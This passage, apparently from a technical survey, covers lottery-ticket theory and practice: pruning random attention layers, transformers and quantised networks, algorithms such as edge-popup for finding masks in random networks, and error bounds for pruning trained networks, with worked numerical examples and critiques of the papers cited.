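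where d_K is the length of the queries and keys. The softmax function turns the scores of position i into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer takes the average of the values with these weights and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O. Usually several such mechanisms, called heads, work side by side and the layer adds up their results.

The fully connected proof imitates one target matrix with two random ones. An attention head has only one random matrix for each target matrix, and pruning a single random matrix cannot generally reproduce a given one. Otsuka and colleagues noticed that the scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product:

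xᵢᵀ (W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d_K) xₖ.

The ticket's query and key matrices don't have to resemble the target's, as long as their product does. If the matrices were single numbers, the target might have 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the ticket 0.9 × 0.4. Two random matrices approximate one target matrix, as in the fully connected proof, but without an added layer. There is no ReLU between them, so the proof doesn't need separate paths for positive and negative inputs. The value and output matrices form a product in the same way.

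For inputs of dimension d, H heads and target matrices with operator norms at most 1, Otsuka and colleagues prove that a ticket within ε exists with probability at least 1 − ε if the source's queries and keys have length

n_K ≥ C d log(8Hα³d^(3/2)/ε).

Here α is a bound on the length of the input vectors and must be at least √d. The values need a similar length.

This is large compared with the heads in real transformers. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has d = 768, 12 heads and d_K = 64. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 22,000·C for each head, or roughly 350·C times GPT-2's d_K. The figure is this large partly because the proof approximates the product matrix entry by entry. That matrix has 589,824 entries, but the two matrices multiplied to form it have only 98,304 weights. A proof that used this factorization might need a much smaller source.

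### How an error passes through the softmax

Suppose pruning changes each score by at most η. Each exponential in the softmax then changes by a factor between e^(−η) and e^η, and so does their sum, which means that every attention weight changes by a factor between e^(−2η) and e^(2η). Since the weights add up to 1, an average of vectors of length at most α moves by at most

α(e^(2η) − 1).

For η = 0.001 this is about 0.002α, regardless of the sequence length. Otsuka and colleagues have an extra factor of √d inside the logarithm, where it makes little difference.

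A more routine argument would give a much worse bound. The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so one could multiply the norm of the score error, at most η√T, by the norm of the input matrix, at most α√T. This gives Tαη, which is 10α for ten thousand vectors when η = 0.001. The required width would then depend on the length of the text.

Since no scaling factor can pass through the softmax, the query and key weights must start at the right scale. The source divides its scores by √n_K, so a wide source with weights between −1 and 1 would reach only a small range of scores. Otsuka and colleagues compensate by drawing the query and key weights uniformly from

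[−n_K^(1/4), n_K^(1/4)].

The two factors of n_K^(1/4) multiply to √n_K and cancel the division. The value and output weights stay between −1 and 1.

### Experiments with attention

Otsuka and colleagues first applied their proof's method to a small problem, in which a single attention head had to estimate the speed of a sequence of points moving around a circle. They pruned 100 random sources to imitate a trained head, choosing the masks with an optimisation program. The average error closely followed 0.8·exp(−0.06n_K), where n_K is the number of hidden dimensions. This gives an error of about 0.002 at n_K = 100, and reducing it tenfold takes about 38 more dimensions. The error stayed bounded as the sequences got longer.

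They then looked for tickets in three sizes of randomly initialised GPT-2, without a target network. The edge-popup algorithm chose which 30% of the weights to keep so that the network would predict text from Wikipedia articles. Multiplying the initial query and key weights by n_K^(1/4), about 2.8, lowered the loss, and the best factor was close to this value in all three models.

This is useful in practice but only weak evidence for the formula. All three models have n_K = 64, so multiplying by the fourth root of n_K or by a constant 2.8 would give nearly the same result. GPT-2's initial weights also have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so even after the multiplication they are far smaller than the weights in the theorem.

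### From one attention layer to a transformer

A transformer alternates attention layers with fully connected ones and has skip connections around both. Otsuka and colleagues prove that a random transformer contains a ticket for any target transformer whose matrices have norms at most 1. The two networks have the same number of blocks, but the fully connected part of each block is twice as deep in the random network as in the target.

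The required width grows much faster with the number of blocks B than it does with the depth of a fully connected network whose norms are at most 1. An error in the input changes the attention scores in proportion to the length of the input vectors, and the resulting change in the attention weights is then applied to vectors of that length. The bound for an attention layer therefore grows with the square of this length, which the proof allows to grow by a factor of 4H√d per block. As a result, the logarithm in the required width grows as B².

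With GPT-2 small's 12 blocks and the smallest permitted α, the first block's error in the proof can be at most about 10⁻⁴⁸⁸·ε. This raises the logarithm from 29 for a single attention layer to about 1,155, so the source must be about 40 times wider. In experiments with untrained targets, the error rose with the number of blocks, but as the hidden dimensions grew, it shrank at the same exponential rate for any number of blocks.

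The theorem leaves out normalisation layers, which almost all practical transformers contain, including the GPT-2 models in the experiments. These layers rescale each vector to a standard size. That would stop the signal from growing, but it could greatly enlarge the error in a very short vector. A proof that included these layers would have to limit this effect, probably by assuming that the target's vectors never become too short.

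### Weights with only two values

An error of 10⁻⁴⁸⁸ is smaller than any positive number a computer can store in double precision. A computer can store only certain values for each weight, and engineers often use fewer values to save memory, which they call quantisation.

In the extreme case, the source's weights are all 1 or −1. Every subset sum is then a whole number, so the sums cannot get close to 0.36 without a scaling factor. Dividing the sums by 100 gives steps of 0.01, but larger values then need many weights. In general, reaching error ε this way takes on the order of 1/ε weights.

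Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2021), in *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved the first theorem for random networks with binary weights. The width these networks need grows as 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. On CIFAR-10, a pruned random network with binary weights and binary activations reached 91.9% accuracy, a record for binary networks at the time.

Sreenivasan, Rajput and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks*, reduced the dependence on ε to powers of log(1/ε) by making the source network deeper as well as wider. Depth helps because two paths that each carry x add up to 2x, and repeating this over more layers gives 4x, 8x and so on. A network can combine these multiples like the digits of a binary number and rescale the result.

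### Exact copies on a grid

Both binary theorems approximate targets whose weights are continuous. If the target's weights also lie on a grid, one can aim for an exact copy instead.

Lueker's theorem does not apply to numbers on a grid, because it assumes that part of the distribution is uniform on an interval. Rounding continuous numbers to the grid does not solve the problem either. With a grid step of 1/256, each rounding can be off by 1/512, so a sum of 20 rounded numbers could miss its target by ten steps.

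*Quantization vs Pruning* uses results on number partitioning, the problem of splitting a list of integers into two groups whose sums differ by a given amount. Finding a subset with sum t is the same problem, because if the whole list adds up to Λ, the remaining numbers add up to Λ − t and the two sums differ by Λ − 2t. For example, the list 8, −5, 2, −1, 7 adds up to 11. The subset −5, 2, 7 has sum 4 and the remaining numbers have sum 7, and the difference of 3 equals 11 − 2 × 4.

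In 2001, Christian Borgs, Jennifer Chayes and Boris Pittel proved that random partitioning problems have a sharp threshold. For n numbers of size up to M, there are typically exponentially many solutions when log₂(M)/n is below 1 and almost certainly none when it is above 1. They also calculated the two averages needed to show, by the second moment method, that a solution is likely to exist.

A source of depth 2L and width C d log₂(1/δ), where δ is now the grid step, can then reproduce a target of width d exactly, provided both networks round their layer outputs suitably. By a counting argument, a two-layer source needs a width of this order. Reducing the depth to L + 1 requires the width to grow by another factor of log(1/δ). The source's grid can be coarser than the target's, because the product of two multiples of 1/16 is a multiple of 1/256.

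However, the proof treats a fixed share of the products as uniform draws, as in the continuous case. This is a problem because 251 is prime, so no product of two multiples of 1/16 between 0 and 1 equals 251/256. Sums of products can still reach this value, for instance 240/256 + 11/256, so the conclusion may well be right, but the exact result needs an argument about products that the continuous case does not.

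The probability bound is also very weak. For a target with N weights, the theorem bounds the failure probability by a constant times N/(log₂(1/δ))^(1/7). With 100,000 weights, this bound drops below 1 only at something like 10³⁵ bits of precision.

### One formula for both cases

Kumar and colleagues replaced the partitioning results with a grid version of the proof that tracks the covered share of an interval. A grid point now counts as covered if it lies within Δ steps of some subset sum. The number of random values needed is of order

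log( (1/δ + 1) / (Δ + 1) ).

An error of Δ steps equals ε = Δδ, so the same expression can be written as log((1 + δ)/(ε + δ)). As the grid becomes finer, this expression approaches log(1/ε). Setting ε = 0 gives log(1/δ + 1), the value for an exact match. For a step of 1/256 and an error of 0.01, the natural logarithm is 4.3, compared with 4.6 for continuous weights and 5.5 for exact copies.

The failure probability again falls exponentially with the number of random values, which removes the weakness of the 2025 bound. This proof also treats a constant share of the products as uniform. The four grid results compare as follows:

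| Result | Source weights | Target weights | Source depth | Order of the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffenderfer and Kailkhura | ±1 | Continuous | 2L | Ld^(3/2)/ε + Ld log(Ld/ε) |
| Sreenivasan and colleagues | ±1 | Continuous | Order L log(dL/ε) | d log²(dL/ε) |
| *Quantization vs Pruning* | Grid | Grid, exact copy | 2L | d log(1/δ) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Grid | Grid, error up to ε | 2L | d log((1/δ + 1)/(Δ + 1)), plus a term for the failure probability |

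A coarse grid also makes the masks easier to compute once the target is known. Few sums are possible, so a program can keep a table of the sums it has reached instead of searching through subsets of real numbers. Kumar and colleagues solved enough subset sum problems for a network of 25 million 8-bit weights in about 33 minutes on one processor, without parallel computation. The much smaller experiment by Pensia and colleagues had taken 21.5 hours on 36 cores.

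The grid theorems cover only fully connected networks. *Quantization vs Pruning* lists convolutional, residual and attention networks as open problems, because shared weights and skip connections further constrain the sums.

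## Finding the subnetwork: worst-case difficulty and working algorithms

The masks in the grid experiments took only half an hour to compute because the target network was already known. In practice, one usually has a random network and labelled examples but no target network. Finding a good mask is then a learning problem, and in the worst case it is as hard as training.

### Why the best mask is hard to find

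Malach and colleagues derived this difficulty from their existence theorem. Suppose an efficient algorithm could find the most accurate mask of a random three-layer network for any data distribution. If the best two-layer network of a given width for that distribution has weights within the allowed limits, a wide enough random network very probably contains a close copy of it. The most accurate mask does at least as well as that copy, so the algorithm would efficiently produce a predictor about as accurate as the best two-layer network. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can do this for every distribution.

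The argument rules out a guarantee for all data, but it doesn't show that typical data are hard. Ordinary training has the same limitation, and gradient descent still works well on many practical problems. Deleting whole neurons from a two-layer network avoids the limitation, but that kind of pruning is much less powerful.

The subset sum problem is hard for another reason, unrelated to learning. Its exact version for whole numbers is NP-complete, as *Quantization vs Pruning* notes, and trying every subset of n numbers takes 2ⁿ steps.

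In the existence proofs, however, n grows only as the logarithm of 1/ε, so 2ⁿ is a power of 1/ε. A group of 15 numbers has 32,768 subsets and a group of 20 has about a million, so a computer can try them all. Even 40 numbers are manageable, because the computer can list the million or so sums of each half and look for one from each that together add up to the target.

A known target therefore splits the search into many small, separate problems. For a network with 266,200 weights and 20 random numbers per weight, a computer must check about 280 billion sums. Without the target, the correct value of each sum is unknown, so one can only measure the error of the whole network, which depends on all 5.3 million mask entries together.

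### How edge-popup works

Chijiwa and colleagues write this search as the problem of minimising the average loss

E[ loss( f(x; θ ⊙ m), y ) ]

over all masks m, where θ stands for the frozen random weights and y for the correct answer to x. Gradient descent needs quantities that can change gradually, but a mask entry can only be 0 or 1.

Zhou and colleagues got around this by training a probability for each weight and drawing a new random mask at every step. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that this made the gradients unstable in large networks, since the search would almost never see the same subnetwork twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, ranks the weights instead:

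1. Freeze the random weights and give each one a random score.
2. In every layer, keep the k% of weights with the highest scores, and compute the loss on a batch of examples with the other weights set to zero.
3. Adjust all the scores to reduce the loss, including those of deleted weights.
4. Repeat with new batches, and take the final ranking as the mask.

Step 3 needs a trick, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the ranking and the loss unchanged. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Edge-popup uses the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if each mask entry were equal to its score. For a weight w that carries the output Z of one neuron to the next, the update is

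s ← s − α·g·w·Z,

where α is the step size and g is the rate at which the loss changes with the receiving neuron's input. The score rises if the weight's contribution wZ would push that input in the direction that lowers the loss. A deleted weight can rise in the ranking this way and return to the network.

For example, suppose a neuron has three incoming connections, which contribute 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4, and the mask keeps two. If the connections' scores are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.44, the mask keeps the first two, and the neuron's input is 0.2. If g = −1 and α = 0.1, the new scores are 0.58, 0.39 and 0.48. The third connection then replaces the second, and the input rises to 1.2.

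Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the rest of the subnetwork stays fixed and the change in the neuron's input is small. But reducing the step size doesn't shrink this change, because a swap always exchanges one whole contribution for another. If the best input in the example were 0.5 and the loss were half the squared error, g would be −0.3. The same swap would still occur, and it would increase the error from 0.3 to 0.7. Single contributions are usually smaller in wide layers, which may be one reason edge-popup works better there.

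### The ImageNet result

Ramanujan and colleagues found that edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. They attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. Widening the network also helped when they held the number of kept weights fixed, so the benefit of width did not come only from keeping more weights.

The best-known edge-popup result, from 2019, used a Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million weights. The weights were random, but all those in the same layer had the same magnitude. Edge-popup kept 30% of them, and the resulting subnetwork of 20.6 million weights classified 73.3% of ImageNet validation images correctly. ResNet-34, a smaller network with 21.8 million weights, reached the same accuracy after ordinary training.

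The search therefore needed a random network about three times as large as the trained one it matched. Training the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1% accuracy, 4.8 percentage points more than the subnetwork found in its random weights. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of ImageNet, for which networks of practical size are less overparameterised than for CIFAR-10.

The search did not save computation either, since it ran for 100 passes through the data and computed gradients as training does. The subnetwork does take less storage, since one only needs to keep the mask, which is about 7.6 megabytes compressed. The trained ResNet-34 takes about 87 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, or 22 at 8 bits.

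### Planting a ticket to see whether a search finds it

When a search finds no good ticket with 1% of the weights, either none exists or the search missed it. To distinguish these cases, Fischer and Burkholz (2021), in *Plant 'n' Seek*, hid known tickets in random networks, because they could not rely on very sparse tickets occurring by chance. For example, a random neuron matches a three-input target neuron to within 0.01 per weight only if all three of its weights are close enough at once, so a network needs on the order of a million random neurons to contain a match.

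Fischer and Burkholz looked for the random neuron most similar to each target neuron, allowing for a difference in scale, and planted a rescaled version of the target neuron there. A ticket copied in unchanged would be easy to spot, because a small network needs larger weights to produce outputs of the same size.

The experiments used networks of depth 5 and width 100 for three tasks: reproducing a single ReLU, ring classification (Circle), and mapping a number to a point on a three-dimensional spiral (Helix). The ReLU task needed no planting, because any path of positive weights through the network computes a ReLU up to a scaling factor. A random path has only positive weights with probability 1/32, so a network of this width almost certainly contains many such paths.

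Edge-popup found a strong ticket for Circle when it kept half of the weights. It also reached reasonable accuracy with 10% of the weights when Fischer and Burkholz lowered the fraction gradually over ten rounds. It found no good subnetwork for either of the other tasks, even the single ReLU. Scale may explain part of this failure, since in related experiments multiplying the output by a fitted factor reduced edge-popup's error on a similar ReLU task. Five other pruning methods, including random deletion, found no strong tickets, but they select subnetworks to be trained afterwards.

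The searches often deleted an entire layer, which stops any signal from reaching the output. The results on Circle hardly improved without noise in the data, so noise was not the main problem.

Fischer and Burkholz also tested VGG16, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10. They trained a subnetwork with 1% of the weights and planted it back in the random network. Edge-popup again did best when it kept half of the weights, and it did not recover the planted ticket. Fischer and Burkholz conclude that the limit on sparsity probably lies in the algorithm. Edge-popup can therefore miss a very sparse ticket that exists. The test can't show that an ordinary random VGG16 contains such a ticket, because the planted network was no longer fully random.

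### Letting the search decide how much to keep

Edge-popup also needs a value of k for every layer, and most users choose the same value for all. In *Double-Scoring* (July 2026), Christopherson and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, using a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. Across 12 uniform densities and some random combinations, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%. The best results came from masks that kept many more weights than the 10% target.

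The method gives each layer twice as many scores as it has weights. The extra scores belong to imaginary connections of weight zero. The search ranks all the connections together and keeps the top half, so the scores determine how many real weights it keeps. In a layer with four weights, for example, the top four could include three real connections or only one, with imaginary connections filling the remaining places. The method can therefore produce any mask without requiring a choice of density for the layer.

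The imaginary connections have no effect on the output, so their scores receive no gradient and act as a fixed set of thresholds. When Christopherson and colleagues froze these scores completely, accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.3% to 79.9%.

To get sparser tickets, they kept less than half of the combined list. The table gives average results over three random networks, each searched or trained with 5,000 images:

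| Method | Weights deleted | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 84.5% |
| Edge-popup | 50% | 84.0% |
| Double-Scoring | 47.6% | 84.1% |
| Double-Scoring | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Edge-popup | 90% | 77.7% |
| Double-Scoring | 90% | 78.0% |
| Edge-popup | 95% | 60.6% |

Christopherson and colleagues emphasise the difference between 82.7% and 77.7% accuracy, which both come from runs set to delete 90% of the weights. But Double-Scoring deleted only 81.3%. When both methods delete 90%, their accuracy is almost the same. This is expected because, in that run, Double-Scoring kept the top 5% of a list twice as long as the layer. The kept entries could include at most 10% of the real weights, and nearly all the entries were real weights. The search was therefore almost identical to edge-popup with k = 10%.

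A test on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network led to the same conclusion. With about 84% of the weights deleted, Double-Scoring reached 46.7% accuracy and edge-popup 46.2%. With about 91% deleted, edge-popup was slightly ahead, at 42.8% against 41.8%. In practice, Double-Scoring has the advantage of finding a good density without repeated trials, in about the same running time as one edge-popup search. The weights it keeps can also be trained afterward, which in one experiment raised the accuracy of a sparse ticket from 82.5% to 83.4%.

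### Gates that open and close gradually

Tsayag and Lindenbaum replaced the ranking with adjustable gates in March 2026. During the search, they multiply each frozen weight by

z = max(0, min(1, μ + noise)),

where μ is trained and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. A gate at 0 deletes the weight, a gate at 1 keeps it, and values in between shrink it. The loss changes smoothly with μ whenever z is strictly between 0 and 1. Because the noise is drawn afresh each time, a gate that is usually closed sometimes opens partway, and the search can then learn that the weight is useful.

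A penalty on the expected number of open gates controls the sparsity. A gate is open with probability Φ(μ/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All gates start at μ = 0.5, where this probability is 84%, and it falls to 16% at μ = −0.5. At the end, the search removes the noise and keeps exactly the weights with μ above zero. This last step can change the network, because a gate with μ = 0.3 and no noise multiplies its weight by 0.3, while the final mask keeps that weight at full size.

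Their CIFAR-10 tickets kept less than a tenth of the weights, while edge-popup worked best with far denser masks. But their ticket reached only 83.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training usually brings a ResNet-50 above 90%, so deleting this many weights lowers accuracy.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum also found tickets in vision transformers, which apply attention to pieces of an image. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-base reached 76% accuracy with 90% of its weights deleted. A Swin-T reached 80% with half of its weights deleted, compared with 87.3% for a trained Swin-T.

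Tsayag and Lindenbaum's comparisons with earlier searches are weaker than these results. They claim nearly twice the sparsity of edge-popup at equal accuracy, based on edge-popup reaching 88% on CIFAR-10 with half the weights of a Wide ResNet-50 deleted. They attribute this figure to Ramanujan and colleagues, who used only smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and tested ResNets on ImageNet. On MNIST, Tsayag and Lindenbaum's gates reached 96% with 45% of the weights deleted. They compare this with 85% for an edge-popup variant, but the rescaled masks of Zhou and colleagues had already reached 97.8% in 2019.

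Savarese, Silva and Maire used gradual masks to search for untrained subnetworks in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019), before Tsayag and Lindenbaum, who describe theirs as the first fully differentiable search for strong tickets. They replaced each mask entry with a smooth function and sharpened it during the search until it was effectively 0 or 1. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, with a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this method reached 75% accuracy with at most a quarter of the weights left, while the random masks of Zhou and colleagues stopped being competitive once they deleted more than half. Gradual masks can also select subnetworks for later training, as in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025).

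### Breeding masks without gradients

Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms*, searched for subnetworks without gradients. The search starts with 100 random masks. In each generation, it combines pairs of masks, flips single entries in about 10% of the masks and adds some new random ones. It then keeps the 100 best, preferring the sparser one when two perform equally well. After the last generation, it goes through the best mask once and deletes every weight whose removal does not reduce accuracy.

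This genetic search beat edge-popup on simple tasks with points in the plane. With points from ten clusters, it averaged 89.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for edge-popup and 99.9% for ordinary training. Rescaling the inputs to a standard range raised the genetic search's accuracy to 99.6%, but Schönberger and colleagues did not rerun edge-popup on the rescaled inputs.

The order changed on 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits, where the mask had 5,550 entries. The genetic search reached 94.0%, edge-popup 97.0% and ordinary training 98.1%. Schönberger and colleagues suggest that their search may get stuck in poor solutions when the mask is large. It probably also does worse because testing a mask gives only one number for the whole mask, while a gradient indicates how to change every score at once. Each test also takes a pass through the training data, so 100 generations of 100 masks require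 at least 10,000 passes.

The search can optimise quantities that have no useful gradient, such as accuracy. Optimising accuracy worked for tasks with two classes but poorly for tasks with many, where Schönberger and colleagues had to switch to the usual loss. On the ten-digit task, the final deletion step raised the share of deleted weights by about 25 percentage points.

### How close the tickets come to ordinary training

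The table compares tickets with trained versions of the same architecture:

| Search | Network and data | Random weights | Deleted | Ticket accuracy | Trained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-popup | Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 69 million | 70% | 73.3% | 78.1% |
| Edge-popup | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25 million | 70% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| Relaxed gates | Swin-T, CIFAR-10 | About 28 million | 50% | 80% | 87.3% |
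| Double-Scoring | Three hidden layers, FashionMNIST | 334,000 | 47.6% | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| Genetic search | One hidden layer, 8×8 digits | 5,550 | About 50% before final deletion | 94.0% | 98.1% |

The smallest gap, 0.4 points, comes from an easy task with only 5,000 training images, and having so few images also limits how well ordinary training can do. The three newer methods were tested on small images or points in the plane, so it is unclear whether any of them would improve on edge-popup's ImageNet result. Christopherson and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to try transformers and larger benchmarks.

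Searching for a mask can be useful at small scale when storage matters more than accuracy on new data. *LotteryCodec* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such a search to compress images. The sender and receiver generate the same random network from a shared seed. For each image, the sender looks for a mask that makes the network turn pixel coordinates into the right colours, then transmits the mask with some additional data. A mask entry takes at most one bit, whereas a weight in earlier methods of this kind typically takes more than 13, so the random network can have several times as many weights as a trained one and still need fewer bits.

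The transmitted data also include a small trained network that guides the random one, so the result doesn't depend on the mask alone. With this addition, Wu and colleagues compressed images more efficiently than VTM, the reference software for a leading video compression standard.

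## Error bounds for pruning a trained network

The existence theorems start with a tolerance and make the random network large enough to meet it. A trained network's size and weights are already fixed, so one can only delete weights, measure how much each layer's output changes on sample data, and calculate how much those changes can alter the final output. The resulting bound applies only to that network, and usually only to the data used for the measurements, not to every input in a ball.

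### Deleting one weight and repairing the others

Dong, Chen and Pan (2017), in *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon*, measure each layer's error before the activation, with the inputs that the layer received in the trained network. If a neuron's weights change by a vector δ, its mean squared error over n examples is

E = δᵀΨδ, with Ψ = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼyⱼᵀ,

where yⱼ is the layer's input for example j. The entries of Ψ are the average products of pairs of inputs. This quadratic formula is exact, because a weighted sum is linear in its weights. A ReLU cannot enlarge the error, so E also limits the error after the activation.

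Deleting weight w_q fixes one entry of δ at −w_q. The other weights may change to compensate, and the best such repair leaves an error of

E = w_q² / [Ψ⁻¹]_qq.

Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each of its inputs has a mean square of 1. The average product of the first two inputs is 0.9, and the other average products are zero. Deleting the weight 0.3 without changing the others causes a root-mean-square error of 0.3. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.77 reduces this error to 0.13, because the first two inputs carry nearly the same information. If the weight 0.2 is deleted instead, adjusting the other weights cannot reduce the error below 0.2. Deleting the smallest weight therefore causes a larger error than deleting the weight 0.3 and adjusting the first.

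The idea comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, an early 1990s method that used second derivatives of the whole network's training error. That method needed a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. In the layer-wise version, all neurons in a layer share the same matrix Ψ, so a layer with 784 inputs and 300 neurons has 235,200 weights but needs only a 784×784 matrix.

Dong and colleagues' formula gives half the error above, because their second derivatives lack a factor of 2. This doesn't change the ranking of the weights, but a bound computed from the formula would be too small by a factor of √2.

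### From layer errors to the final output

Let ε_k be the root-mean-square error of layer k. For a ReLU network with L layers, Dong and colleagues prove that the error of the final output over the same data is at most

Σ_k ε_k · ‖Ŵ_(k+1)‖_F ⋯ ‖Ŵ_L‖_F,

where the last layer's error has no factor. The Frobenius norm ‖Ŵ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The proof uses the same add-and-subtract step as the existence proofs, so it works for any way of choosing the weights.

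The proof also works with the operator norm, which can be much smaller than the Frobenius norm. A 100×100 matrix of independent random weights with operator norm 1 has a Frobenius norm of about 5. Over nine such layers, the Frobenius norms multiply the bound on an early error by about two million, while the operator norms leave it unchanged. Dong and colleagues argue that a large product is harmless because the network's output grows by the same factor. The output doesn't grow in this example, because a layer with operator norm 1 cannot lengthen its input.

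The method itself worked well. On a digit-recognition network with layers of 300, 100 and 10 neurons, Dong and colleagues deleted 93% of the weights, which raised the error rate from 1.76% to 3.10%. After 510 steps of retraining, it was 1.82%. Deleting 92% of the weights by magnitude raised the error rate to 81.32% before retraining.

However, a smaller layer error does not always mean better accuracy. When they pruned only the middle layer of this network, their method kept 3.4% of the layer's weights and changed its output by 70% of its size. An earlier method, Net-Trim, kept 19% of the weights and changed the output by 13%. Yet the network's error rate was lower with their method (11.34%) than with Net-Trim (13.24%).

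### Net-Trim: sparse weights from a convex problem

*Net-Trim* (Aghasi, Abdi and colleagues, 2016) replaces each layer's weights with new ones that have the smallest sum of absolute values subject to two conditions, which tends to make many of them exactly zero. The new layer must nearly reproduce every positive output of the trained layer, and where a trained neuron outputs zero, the new weighted sum must not be positive. These conditions make the problem convex, so a solver can find the best solution.

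Aghasi and colleagues' theorem applies to a network rescaled so that the absolute weights in each layer add up to 1. If each layer's error over the data is at most ε, the final error of an L-layer network is at most Lε. This holds because no layer enlarges an incoming error. The trained weights meet the pruning conditions, so the absolute sum of the pruned weights in each layer cannot exceed 1.

This bound is looser than the rescaling makes it look. In the original network, each later layer multiplies the bound by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For the random 100×100 matrix, that sum is about 400, while the Frobenius norm is 5 and the operator norm is 1.

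A cascade version prunes the layers in order and feeds each one the output of the layers already pruned. It allows each layer an error of up to √γ times the error that the layer's original weights would make on this altered input, for some γ > 1. The final error is then at most γ^((L−1)/2)·ε. For ten layers and γ = 1.1, that is 1.54ε instead of 10ε, but the layers cannot be pruned in parallel.

Aghasi and colleagues also analyze how much data is needed to find a sparse layer. Suppose that s nonzero weights reproduce a neuron's outputs exactly and that its N inputs are independent standard normal numbers. Net-Trim with ε = 0 recovers these weights from (11s + 7)μ log N examples, with probability above 1 − N^(1−μ) for any μ > 1. With N = 10,000, s = 20 and μ = 2, about 4,200 examples are enough. With N = 784 and the same s and μ, the formula gives about 3,000, far more than the number of unknown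 weights, so the result is useful only for wide layers. The assumption about the inputs is realistic for the first layer at most.

Net-Trim also used a lot of memory. Dong and colleagues calculated that one of its matrices would take 65.7 gigabytes for 1,000 MNIST images. Aghasi, Abdi and Romberg later developed a faster solver in *Fast Convex Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

### Sampling the weights to keep

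Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds*, choose which weights to keep by random sampling, favouring important ones. A weight's importance is the largest share it contributes to its neuron's sum on any example in a small sample. The method treats positive and negative weights separately and rescales the weights it draws so that the sum is correct on average. For example, if it makes five draws and a weight has probability 0.1 on each, every draw of that weight adds twice its value.

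Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every output is within a factor of 1 ± ε of its original value. This holds for a new input from the same distribution, which the bounds of Dong and colleagues and Net-Trim do not cover. The theorem makes two assumptions about the data:

- A weight's share must come within a constant factor K of its maximum often enough for a small sample to reveal it.
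- Strong cancellation between positive and negative contributions must be rare.

Cancellation matters because the error is relative. If a neuron's positive contributions add up to 3 and its negative ones to −2, its output is 1, and a 1% error in the positive part changes the output by 3%. The cancellation factor Δ is the sum of the absolute contributions divided by the size of the output, here 5. For a network with D weight matrices and N neurons, the number of draws per neuron is about

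32 D² P² S K log(8N/δ) / ε²,

where P is the product of the estimated cancellation factors of this layer and all later ones, and S is the sum of the importances. Halving ε quadruples the number of draws.

These numbers can be enormous, partly because the method adds a safety margin to each estimated Δ. In a network of width 100 and depth 10, with δ = 0.01, the margin alone is about 213. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives at least 2·10¹¹ draws for an output neuron with only 100 weights, so the theorem guarantees no compression here. However, in experiments on networks with two to five hidden layers, Baykal and colleagues could delete about 85% of the weights on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and about half on CIFAR-10, without much loss of accuracy.

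### Adding neurons one at a time

In *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*, Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020) build a subnetwork by adding neurons to an empty network instead of removing them from a full one. The full network has two layers, and its output is the average of N neurons. Each step adds the neuron that makes the average of the chosen neurons fit the training data best, and the same neuron can be chosen more than once.

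If the data are bounded and the activation is bounded and Lipschitz, the squared loss after n steps is at most L* + O(1/n), where L* is the lowest loss that any weighted average of the N neurons can reach. The loss falls faster, as O(1/n²), if the network is large enough that weighted averages of its neurons can exactly fit the training labels and every set of labels within some distance γ > 0 of them.

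Both rates come from tracking a vector D, the sum of the chosen neurons' deviations from the correct answers, with one entry per training example. The average of n chosen neurons has error D/n. If some weighted average fits the labels, there is always a neuron whose deviation does not point in the direction of D. Adding it increases the squared length of D by at most a constant, so after n steps the squared length is at most proportional to n and the loss to 1/n. With the extra room γ, there is always a neuron whose deviation points against D. The length of D then stays bounded, so the loss falls as 1/n².

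Ye and colleagues compare this with a known bound for training n neurons directly by gradient descent, which is 1/n plus a usually small term. They conclude that pruning a large network is provably better, but both results are upper bounds, so the comparison does not prove that direct training must do worse. In a simulation with N = 1,000, the measured losses followed the two rates.

They also prove that a sufficiently wide network trained by gradient descent meets the condition for the faster rate with high probability. The proof assumes, among other things, a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU. It applies even after zero training steps, so it covers random networks. The result is not quite a strong lottery ticket, because the same neuron can be chosen several times, and *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021) points out that this is equivalent to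 changing its output weight. The guarantee covers only the training examples, so it doesn't conflict with the lower bounds for deleting whole neurons.

### How errors grow in language models

Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often prune it in one pass and use layer errors to choose which weights to delete. Two common methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, use the quantities from the three-weight example. Wanda deletes the weights with the smallest product of magnitude and input size, which measures the error from deleting a weight without adjusting the others. SparseGPT uses the inverse matrix both to choose which weights to delete and to adjust the ones that remain.

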